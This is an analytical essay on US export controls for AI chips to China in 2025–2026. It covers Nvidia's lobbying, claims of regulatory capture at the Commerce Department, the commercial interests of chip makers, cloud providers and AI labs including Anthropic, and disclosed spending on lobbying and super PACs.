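Early in September the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, asked the armed services committees to strip out all three chip bills. It argued that the bills would weaken America's position in world markets, and it called the 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity." Curi reported that Anthropic left the association in protest. A spokesperson for the group said its position reflected a "broad consensus" of members. Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's main rivals,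 thus belonged to an organisation lobbying on Nvidia's side, although OpenAI had told the White House the year before that it wanted to keep controls on advanced chips.

Nvidia and AMD had also stepped up contact with the White House and senior Commerce officials, according to Mills's summary of a Politico report of 29 September. They wanted the officials to persuade legislators to remove or soften the provisions, and repeated Huang's argument that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip industry. Huang was due at the White House on the day of the report to discuss AI with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. A week earlier he and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended the state dinner for Xi. Warren had written to Trump before the visit asking for an assurance that Huang would not be at the negotiating table.

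Nvidia also worked through the chip makers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct the association's lobbying, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Sources told CBS that he spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

This time the companies mostly lost. The negotiators' text contains all three bills, but in a softer form that still lets Commerce license the H200. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the late surge of support to bipartisan anger at Huang and doubts about Nvidia's compliance. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott, the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed, gave it on the day of the hearing.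 An industry that had captured Congress should have been able to survive one scandal. If chip makers have captured anybody, it is more likely to be the Commerce Department than Congress.

The most damaging evidence for the charge concerns Commerce Secretary Lutnick. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action to curb Nvidia's sales to China three times, and that Lutnick stalled even after a confrontation in the Oval Office. If that is accurate, a regulator was holding up the president's instructions in the industry's favour, which goes well beyond agreeing with the industry. However, the report's sources are anonymous, and Lutnick might have had other reasons to delay, such as protecting a trade negotiation.

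In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released documents showing that Commerce had approved the sale of more than 800,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, including H200s, as Carter (2026) reported in *Commerce greenlit over 800,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China*. The approved chips may not all have been shipped, and Nvidia announced the same month that it would stop selling the H200 in China. But the number of approvals shows that case-by-case review did little to restrict sales.

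### What senators asked Huang

Much of the December hearing dealt with smuggling and with Huang's private life. The exchanges on policy were shorter and more useful.

Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked Jensen Huang why he supported selling chips to a country that he agreed was a threat. Huang answered that older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the US government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang avoided her question by deferring to the government, since she was asking what the government ought to permit. He had spent much of the previous two years telling officials that they should permit more.

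Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power to users who may have links to China's military. Huang said that these users were "not my customers" and that nobody in his position could easily identify them. He is probably right, but if the chip maker cannot check the end user, somebody else has to. That is an argument for licensing remote access, as Congress has now proposed in the defence bill.

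Huang also described Fleet Intelligence, a Nvidia system that helps verify where chips are, and acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it. A voluntary system is weak because a buyer with something to hide will be the first to decline it. The Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory. Scott told Huang he hoped for "full throated" support for his colleagues' export-control bills, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*, a partial transcript published by Decoding Fox News (2026).

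In her opening statement, Warren accused the Commerce Department of clearing Nvidia's exports and reportedly muzzling investigators looking into Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. She later asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling. "Not that I recall," he replied, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, an agency that declined to investigate could be captured even if Congress never changed the rules.

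### Nvidia's reply and the innocent explanations

Nvidia said after the hearing that Huang had made clear its compliance with export law and its "broad commitment to partner with government." A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Both statements respond to an accusation of crime, but a company can capture policy without breaking the law, because lobbying and most donations are legal.

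The White House said that its policy had been "very consistent" and that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators. Blackwell chips stayed off limits to China throughout, but policy on less advanced chips was not consistent. The administration restricted the H20 in April, released it in July, and then moved to allow the H200 as well.

Trade with Beijing explains the H20 reversal better than it explains the others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in July 2025. If he meant it, the April restriction had been leverage, and Washington lifted it as part of a deal. The chips were a slightly odd thing to offer Beijing, which discouraged its own companies from buying them. But Chinese officials plainly dislike the controls themselves. When the Senate moved the three bills into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global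 supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Officials may also have agreed with Huang from the start. Lutnick and Sacks came from finance and venture capital, and both would naturally think about market share and platforms. A government that appoints such people will tend to favour exports whether or not Nvidia lobbies. This explains the general direction of policy, but not why the same officials first restricted the H20.

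The fear of helping Huawei is the most substantial of these reasons, and recent figures give it mixed support. According to Mills, the research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about half. Huang can say he warned of this. Yet most of that fall would come in a year when Washington was willing to license the H200. If Beijing is steering its companies towards Huawei regardless, allowing Nvidia to sell in China does little to stop the shift.

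### Telling persuasion from capture

An official who hears Huang's case, finds it convincing and changes the rules has not been captured, even if the decision turns out badly. To outsiders, though, the decision looks the same as a favour. The two differ in how the official reached the decision and what would have changed it.

BIS's files would help most in judging the charge of capture. Its staff assess what China could do with a chip, and their recommendations on the H20 and H200 must exist in some form. If political appointees overruled the staff, it matters a great deal whether the appointees answered the objections or ignored them. The charge would be weaker if records showed that Lutnick held his view before Nvidia contacted him, and stronger if they showed that Nvidia's lawyers supplied the text of the policy.

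Another test is whether officials reconsider a policy when their reasons for it fail. Lutnick defended H20 sales by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Someone who sincerely believed that should have begun to doubt it once Chinese buyers turned to Huawei anyway. An official who kept approving sales and found a new justification each time would look captured, and the move from allowing the fourth-best chip to allowing the second-best is an early sign of that. But a fully captured government would not have kept Blackwell out of China or taken a quarter of the H200 revenue. The government also gave AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, the same terms as the H200, so the new policy was not a personal favour to Huang.

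It also matters whether opponents could hear and answer the argument. Huang declined to testify at a public hearing in June 2026, as Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). He then had a private dinner with Republican senators, according to a later Warren statement published by the committee. Private meetings are an ordinary part of lobbying, and Amodei met Warren alone in February. But if Huang tells senators something false at a private dinner, nobody who knows better is there to correct him.

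Congress may soon obtain some of this evidence. Scott has demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records and correspondence on the matter, and his committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December. According to *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* (Curi, 2026), Warren is set to take over the committee in the new Congress and would then have the power to request Lutnick's call logs and the licensing files.

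## Which firms gain and lose from export controls

When Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the chip bills, they were defending a trade that earns money for few other American companies. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a response to Jensen Huang's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, examines each layer of Huang's "five-layer cake" model of the AI industry and concludes that "only Nvidia and AMD win" from selling AI chips to China. This is a little too strong, because suppliers such as Micron, which makes memory for the chips, also earn more when Nvidia sells more. But most large American technology companies buy or rent AI chips and have no obvious reason to want more competition for them.

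The industry's trade associations have nevertheless fought most export controls, though one would expect much of the industry to welcome them, or at least not to resist them. This is partly because a company can gain from one control and lose from another.

### How positions change with the rule

In February 2025 Microsoft published a blog post opposing the AI Diffusion Rule. The company accepted that national security provisions were important but said the rule "goes beyond what's needed" (Jones 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). Oracle had also lobbied against the rule, whose caps would have limited both companies' data centres abroad.

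By November Microsoft was supporting the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Nvidia's Chinese customers. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed it, while Meta and Google did not comment. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft supported the bill publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it.

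*Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (investingLive, 2025) reports that supporters of the GAIN AI Act favoured a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, which helps to explain Microsoft's two positions. With that status, Microsoft could have sent chips to its own data centres abroad, roughly the freedom it had wanted in February. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted Microsoft, the Act would have restricted sales to Chinese companies competing with Microsoft for chips.

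Google's silence may also have a commercial explanation. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so priority in buying Nvidia's chips is worth less to Google than to Microsoft. If more Nvidia chips stayed in America, Google's TPUs would also face more competition. But Amazon designs its own chips too and backed the bill, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

Cloud providers could lose more from controls on remote access, because they would then have to apply for licences themselves. In September 2025 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) warned Congress that the Remote Access Security Act could make American companies less competitive. It acknowledged improvements in a Senate version but wanted a more specific definition of what the bill covered.

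Companies that make chipmaking equipment also care about whom a rule restricts. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that when the United States stopped its own companies from supplying certain Chinese chip makers, those chip makers bought more machines from ASML, a Dutch toolmaker. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales only several years later, under American pressure. An American toolmaker that has to give up Chinese orders would presumably want ASML restricted too.

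As proposed, the MATCH Act would press allied governments to hold their toolmakers to the same export controls as American ones. It would also extend the controls from named companies to all of China and restrict servicing of machines that Chinese factories already have. American toolmakers would lose business they still do in China, and this loss probably matters more to them than the harm the act would do to ASML. ChinaTalk argues that nobody in the West except the toolmakers gains from exporting the tools.

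Firms that track shipments of sensitive technology may have the most direct commercial interest in tighter controls, since they could hope to sell their expertise if tracking became compulsory. In June 2026 a group of them endorsed the Chip Security Act, as Perlo (2026) reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They are bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's sense, though they may also be right that tracking would work. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, by ITI's Mike Flynn, argues that tracking would make foreign customers distrust American chips and buy elsewhere, and that Congress should give BIS more staff instead. Flynn's prediction is no less convenient for ITI, whose members include Nvidia, than the tracking firms' prediction is for them.

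It is less clear whether startups gain or lose. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2025) told Congress that chip shortages regularly push smaller American buyers to the back of the queue, and that the GAIN AI Act would help them. But the act would only have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, not small American buyers priority over large ones, so Microsoft and Amazon could have taken most of the extra chips and rented them to startups. Many startups also build products on Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, and those startups would lose something if a chip shortage in China made the next models worse.

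| Type of firm | What it could gain from tighter controls | What it could lose | Stated position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer (Nvidia, AMD) | Very little | Sales to China | Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act | The Decoder |
| Toolmaker | Less foreign competition, if allies adopt the same limits | Chinese orders and servicing work | ITI, a wider industry group, opposes the MATCH Act | Curi |
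| Cloud provider (Microsoft, Amazon) | Earlier deliveries of chips | Business abroad, if a rule limits overseas data centres or remote access | Microsoft opposed the Diffusion Rule; both backed the GAIN AI Act | Jones; The American Bazaar |
| Frontier lab (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Weaker Chinese competitors, and more or cheaper chips | Nvidia's goodwill | Anthropic supports all three chip bills of 2026; OpenAI belongs to ITI, which opposes them | Curi |
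| Startup | A better place in the queue | Cheap Chinese models to build on | ARI, an advocacy group, backed the GAIN AI Act partly on startups' behalf | ARI |
| Shipment tracker | New customers | Very little | A group of these firms backs the Chip Security Act | Perlo |

A frontier lab loses little by supporting chip controls. According to Jones, Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that the Diffusion Rule was "less immediate concern to me because it's farther up in the supply chain." Two months later, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to make the rule stricter.

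### What a lab could save on chips

Export controls weaken a lab's Chinese competitors, which is the advantage Nvidia complains about, and they might also let the lab pay less for chips. Sleepy accuses Anthropic of wanting the law so that it can get chips from Nvidia sooner and negotiate a lower price.

Suppose a lab buys $20 billion of chips a year, and a ban on sales to China leaves 10% more chips for everyone else. Suppose also that the elasticity of demand is 2, which means that a 1% fall in price makes buyers want 2% more chips. For buyers to take the extra 10%, the price must fall by about

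$$\frac{10\%}{2} = 5\%$$

and the lab saves $1 billion on the chips it was going to buy anyway. That would be worth having, but it is only about 1.5% of the $65 billion a year at which Anthropic's revenue was running in August 2026.

This calculation assumes that Nvidia makes as many chips as before. That is realistic for a few months, because factories take a long time to build and Nvidia places its orders far ahead. Given longer, Nvidia would order fewer chips from TSMC, or TSMC would expand more slowly. If production falls by $e_s$ per cent for every 1% fall in price, the price drops by only about

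$$\frac{10\%}{2 + e_s}$$

and the saving shrinks accordingly:

| Fall in production for each 1% fall in price | Fall in chip prices | The lab's yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $1 billion |
| 2% | 2.5% | $500 million |
| 8% | 1% | $200 million |
| 38% | 0.25% | $50 million |

Over many years, the last row is closer to the truth than the first. If manufacturers can build as much capacity as customers will pay for, the price settles near the cost of making another chip, whether or not China is buying. ARI cited forecasts that advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, would remain a bottleneck through the end of 2028. Huang expects bottlenecks to clear within two or three years. On either view the saving is temporary, and it could eventually turn into a loss because Nvidia would have fewer sales to fund the design of new chips.

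Nvidia may not cut its prices. It has about 80% of the AI chip market, according to investingLive, so it can keep prices the same and let customers wait. The lab would then get its chips sooner rather than more cheaply. Either way, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all benefit, so none of them would gain much advantage over the others.

Anthropic's existing contracts also limit what it could save. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The two commitments total about $27.5 billion a year while both contracts run, so the $20 billion in the example is plausible. But cheaper Nvidia chips would not reduce those minimum payments, and Google and Amazon supply Anthropic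 with their own chips.

The example also assumes that Chinese orders displace American ones, and there is little evidence for this. ARI pointed out that customers had booked up Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2024. But Nvidia needed a licence to sell those chips to China, and BIS would almost certainly have refused one, so the queue included few if any legal Chinese orders. Chinese demand could have lengthened the queue only indirectly, if Nvidia's weaker chips for China used packaging or memory that Blackwell also needed. That is possible, but a full order book does not show that it happened. Nvidia denies that its foreign sales have ever left American customers without chips.

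Gains and losses also depend on the chip. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act would restrict even older chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export controls. American buyers are unlikely to want many of these, since they can buy better ones. When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars, which it probably would not have done if American data centres had been eager to buy the chips at a similar price.

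The H200 is a stronger case for displacement because American companies also buy it and could use chips that would otherwise go to China. But Nvidia had sold none to China by late February 2026, so Trump's decision to allow the sales cannot have taken many chips from Americans in its first months.

### What share prices show

If American customers bought every chip that Nvidia could not sell to China, at the same price, a ban would cost Nvidia almost nothing. Suppliers' losses are therefore a rough guide to how many of the banned sales they replace with sales to American customers.

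Crosignani and colleagues studied how American suppliers' share prices reacted when BIS put their Chinese customers on one of its lists. They examined 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. For each event, they estimated how the supplier's share price would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and compared that with its actual movement from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after it. The shares fell by about 2.5% more than expected, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and all of them together $130 billion.

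Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the customers they had lost in China with new ones at home or in friendly countries. They also became more cautious than the law required, ending 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, probably because they feared that those customers would pass goods on to listed companies. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment fell compared with those of similar firms, but their investment did not fall significantly.

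These results support the chip makers' complaint that export controls are expensive for American companies, but they apply less clearly to Nvidia. The study covers controls on named customers, mostly before BIS began restricting AI chips by performance, and many of the suppliers sold electronic equipment or industrial machinery. Probably few of them had American buyers waiting for their products, as Nvidia has had in recent years. Nvidia's position is closer to theirs with the H20, which it designed for China, than with the H200.

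In a later study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that the suppliers' share prices recovered, and they suggested two possible reasons. Investment funds may have sold in a hurry and pushed prices too low for a while, in which case the $130 billion overstates the damage. Or investors may have decided that companies dependent on China were riskier and demanded a higher return for holding their shares. In that case, the later gains were compensation for the risk, and the original loss was real.

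A similar test became possible for Anthropic when it began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. On 8 December, negotiators released the defence bill with its three chip measures, which gave investors a reason to bid up Anthropic's shares if they thought the measures would protect it from Chinese competition. One day's trading would be poor evidence in such a volatile market, but a consistent pattern over several export-control decisions would show what investors think the controls are worth to a lab.

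### Who invests in whom

Sleepy also charges that Anthropic's biggest backers are Nvidia's strongest competitors. The facts are mostly right. Lichtenberg reports from Anthropic's prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. At the $83 offer price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon has invested about $18 billion, the same figure it gives in its quarterly accounts.

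Both companies also supply Anthropic with chips. Sleepy describes an Amazon cluster with more than a million of its Trainium2 chips, and an agreement that lets Anthropic use up to a million of Google's TPUs. From 2027, Google and Broadcom, another chip designer, are to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of newer TPUs. Broadcom also finances part of Anthropic's computing, having agreed to accept up to $42 billion in promissory notes instead of cash for rented chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which adds to the debt each quarter.

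But Nvidia also invests in the labs. It put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, according to Sleepy, and had promised Anthropic up to $10 billion the previous November. When Anthropic went public, Nvidia committed $10 billion to a $26 billion sale of non-voting shares to Anthropic's suppliers, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). AMD, Micron and Microsoft also bought some of those shares. Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for cloud services, as Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

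| Company | Financial interest in Anthropic | What it supplies to Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110 billion of cloud services, including Trainium chips | Lichtenberg; Sleepy |
| Google | 13.4%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services, including TPUs | Lichtenberg; Sleepy |
| Microsoft | Part of the $26 billion share sale | At least $44.9 billion of cloud services | Lichtenberg; Sean |
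| Nvidia | $10 billion of the share sale | Chips that Anthropic rents through Microsoft | Technopolis News; Sleepy |
| Broadcom | Part of the share sale, and up to $42 billion in notes | Leased chips | Lichtenberg; Rijo |

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company through a special class of stock. It therefore does not follow that Anthropic wants export controls because Amazon and Google do. The two companies have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of competitors in which they have invested. Cloud providers also bring in customers, and those who bought Claude through a provider's marketplace accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

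It is unclear whether Amazon and Google would want to keep Nvidia out of China, since Nvidia chips that stay in America compete with their own Trainium and TPU chips for American customers. They have a better reason to want the controls as Anthropic shareholders. If the controls raised Anthropic's value by 1%, Amazon would gain about $1.6 billion and Google about $1.5 billion, more than the lab itself saved in the most generous version of the chip example. Yet Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, while Google, with a similar stake, said nothing. Anthropic has also asked for controls on remote access to chips, which would burden both companies.

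Nvidia's stake in Anthropic gives it little reason to change its position on exports. Huang said the H20 ban alone cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales. If half of those sales were profit, Nvidia's $10 billion holding would have to rise in value by 75% to make up the loss. The investment did not stop Anthropic from supporting controls either. Two weeks after Nvidia promised the money in November 2025, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra asked senators to keep H200-class chips out of China.

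Nvidia and Anthropic would have conflicting interests even if neither sold anything abroad. Nvidia benefits from cheap models because they attract more users, who need more chips. A closed lab like Anthropic would prefer cheap chips and expensive models. According to Sleepy, Nvidia is spending $26 billion over five years on its own open models and agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share such models, for $12.93 billion. Some of the hostility over China may be about who keeps the profits from AI.

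### Why Anthropic left its trade association and its rivals stayed

Anthropic left ITI in September 2026 because the association was urging Congress to drop the three chip bills, while Google, OpenAI and Nvidia remained members. ITI told Curi that its members were "aligned" in thinking the bills "undermine the American tech stack."

ITI had taken this position before. In December 2024 it joined four other trade associations in a letter urging the Biden administration to reconsider its draft AI export controls (Software & Information Industry Association, 2024). In September 2025 it criticised the Chip Security Act and remote-access controls. Anthropic acted when Congress was close to passing bills that Anthropic wanted and its own trade association was trying to stop.

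Google and OpenAI may not agree with everything in ITI's letter. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026) puts ITI's membership at 80 companies, and the association lobbies on many other subjects, so a company that dislikes one letter can still have reasons to remain a member. However, neither lab joined Anthropic's public break, although both compete with Chinese models and need large numbers of chips.

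ChinaTalk suggests that companies may fear Huang's retaliation. Nvidia decides which customers get scarce chips first, and a company that campaigns against its exports might expect to wait longer. Huang told Patel that this does not happen, but customers can rarely tell whether a late delivery is a punishment or the result of a shortage. The worry therefore remains, and it can keep a lab quiet even if Nvidia never threatens it.

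Fear of Nvidia explains OpenAI's response to export controls better than Google's. OpenAI accepted $30 billion from Nvidia, while Google has its own chips and should be among the companies least afraid of losing access to Nvidia's. Anthropic is partly protected because it can use Trainium chips and TPUs, but it also rents Nvidia chips through Microsoft and would suffer if they arrived late. Dependence on Nvidia can only partly explain which companies spoke about the controls and which stayed silent.

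Google's cloud business is a better explanation for its position. Stricter rules on remote access would make Google check who is renting its computers, and it had already asked the White House not to burden American cloud providers. OpenAI has more to lose than Anthropic if controls spread to other countries, since it has been trying to expand abroad. Anthropic has already given up its Chinese-owned customers under its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic still tells investors that new American restrictions, or retaliation from Beijing, could narrow its market. But a lab that still served Chinese-owned businesses would have more to lose.

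Companies also had to consider the White House, which opposed the three bills, according to Semafor. Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic with a supply-chain designation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Other labs could see that a quarrel with the administration might hurt even a company that eventually won in court.

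Anthropic may also have a stronger commercial interest in export controls than its rivals do. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it could survive a fall in the price of AI models much more easily. Anthropic depends on selling access to Claude, largely to businesses, which have the engineers to switch to a cheaper open-weight model. Either a larger commercial stake or a more sincere belief in controls would make Anthropic more willing to fight for them.

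Google and OpenAI can also leave the lobbying to Anthropic. If the bills hold back Chinese developers or free up chips, every American lab benefits, including those whose trade association tried to stop the bills. Suppose the controls are worth $1 billion a year to each of the three labs. Anthropic still has a reason to spend a few million dollars lobbying for them, but Google and OpenAI can get the same benefit without upsetting Nvidia or the president.

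## What lobbying records show about money and results

Anthropic has done most of the labs' open lobbying for chip controls, and it has not cost much. The company spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Those totals cover all its federal lobbying, not just chips. All organisations spent $5.33 billion on federal lobbying in 2025 (LegiList, *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*), so Anthropic accounted for about $1 in every $1,700.

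### What each company spent

These figures are public because companies that lobby the federal government must disclose every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised, and which houses of Congress and agencies they contacted.

| Company | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | $4.4 million | – |
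| Google (Alphabet) | $13.10 million | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | – | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | – | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | – | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Most of the 2025 totals come from the newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The 2026 figures come from Axios's *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) that Meta remained the biggest spender in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million.

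Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft lobby on everything from children's online safety to taxes, so their total spending is of little use for measuring their lobbying on AI, let alone chips. Nvidia and the labs lobby on fewer issues, and their spending has grown much faster. Nvidia spent seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than five times that in the second quarter of 2026, when it outspent Nvidia.

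OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and $37 million since the start of 2024, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO reports a 23% rise from the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But the three companies' own totals for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. According to LegiList, companies are already supposed to include those fees in their own totals, so adding them would count the same money twice. If the companies' own totals also rose by 23%, they spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

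These are small sums for the companies. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $8 million a year on lobbying, or 0.012% of the $65 billion a year it was earning in August 2026. Companies can still have a lot of influence at this level of spending, because a handful of officials decide on chip licences and it costs very little to send somebody to talk to them. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

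### Money for elections

The labs and their investors have put far more into election groups than into lobbying. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to such groups by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to two opposing networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates.

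Leading the Future wants faster AI development and lighter regulation. Its backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The super PAC still had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, after transferring $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Public First Action, which supports safety rules and is the parent of three super PACs, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, which together is about six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025 and the first half of 2026 combined. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic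 CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026), and other Anthropic executives and employees also contributed to the network.

Anthropic (2026) says that Public First Action may use its two gifts only for public education and policy work, and not to influence any candidate's election. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because a group that no longer has to raise $20 million for education can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns.

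One of the network's early campaigns did concern chips. The Spokesman-Review reported that Public First would run advertisements promoting Senator Pete Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips away from China. In December 2025, before Anthropic gave Public First any money, Ricketts had already introduced his bill to freeze the chip limits. The advertisements could have rewarded him for his position and encouraged other senators to follow, but they cannot explain why he adopted it.

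Most of the election fight was about rules for AI models. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and who lost his race. These figures come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

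Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed lost in November, as did the groups' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that super PACs from the AI and cryptocurrency industries were undefeated in safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Counting only the winners would badly overestimate what the money bought, because the candidates in safe races were going to win anyway.

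### What the disclosures leave out

Lobbying disclosures do not divide total spending by subject. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic listed export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement, an Energy Department programme called the Genesis Mission, and AI in health care. It could have spent most of its $1.97 million on chips or hardly any. Disclosures also omit the position a company took, the date of each contact and the official's name. AMD and Nvidia both reported lobbying on changes to export-control rules in early 2026, but we know which changes they wanted only from their public statements.

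Federal lobbying filings may omit some of the most important contacts. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist, so Jensen Huang's meetings with President Trump and Amodei's with senators may barely appear. The filings also exclude lobbying in state capitals, where Anthropic has promoted several AI model laws it favors.

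Trade associations make it harder to tell who paid for what. Nvidia's general counsel helped direct the Semiconductor Industry Association's campaign for chip sales. CBS News put the campaign's cost at $10 million, about twice what Nvidia itself reported spending in 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, was a paying member of the Information Technology Industry Council until September 2026, even though the council was lobbying against the chip bills Anthropic wanted.

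Election money can be even harder to trace, and both sides in the argument over AI rules rely partly on money whose source voters cannot see. Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Anthropic disclosed its own gift, but the group's other backers are not public, according to Citation Needed. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

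### Influence that does not pass through a lobbyist

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, ahead of direct advocacy and academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding and other ties. Of these three, lobbying disclosures are designed to record only direct advocacy. A company that persuades officials to see AI policy mainly as a race with China influences their later decisions, and it may do so through essays and interviews that no lobbying law covers.

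The study shows where informed people think influence happens. It cannot show how well each method works, because it relies on the impressions of only 17 experts. Agenda-setting may be the most common answer partly because it is the vaguest.

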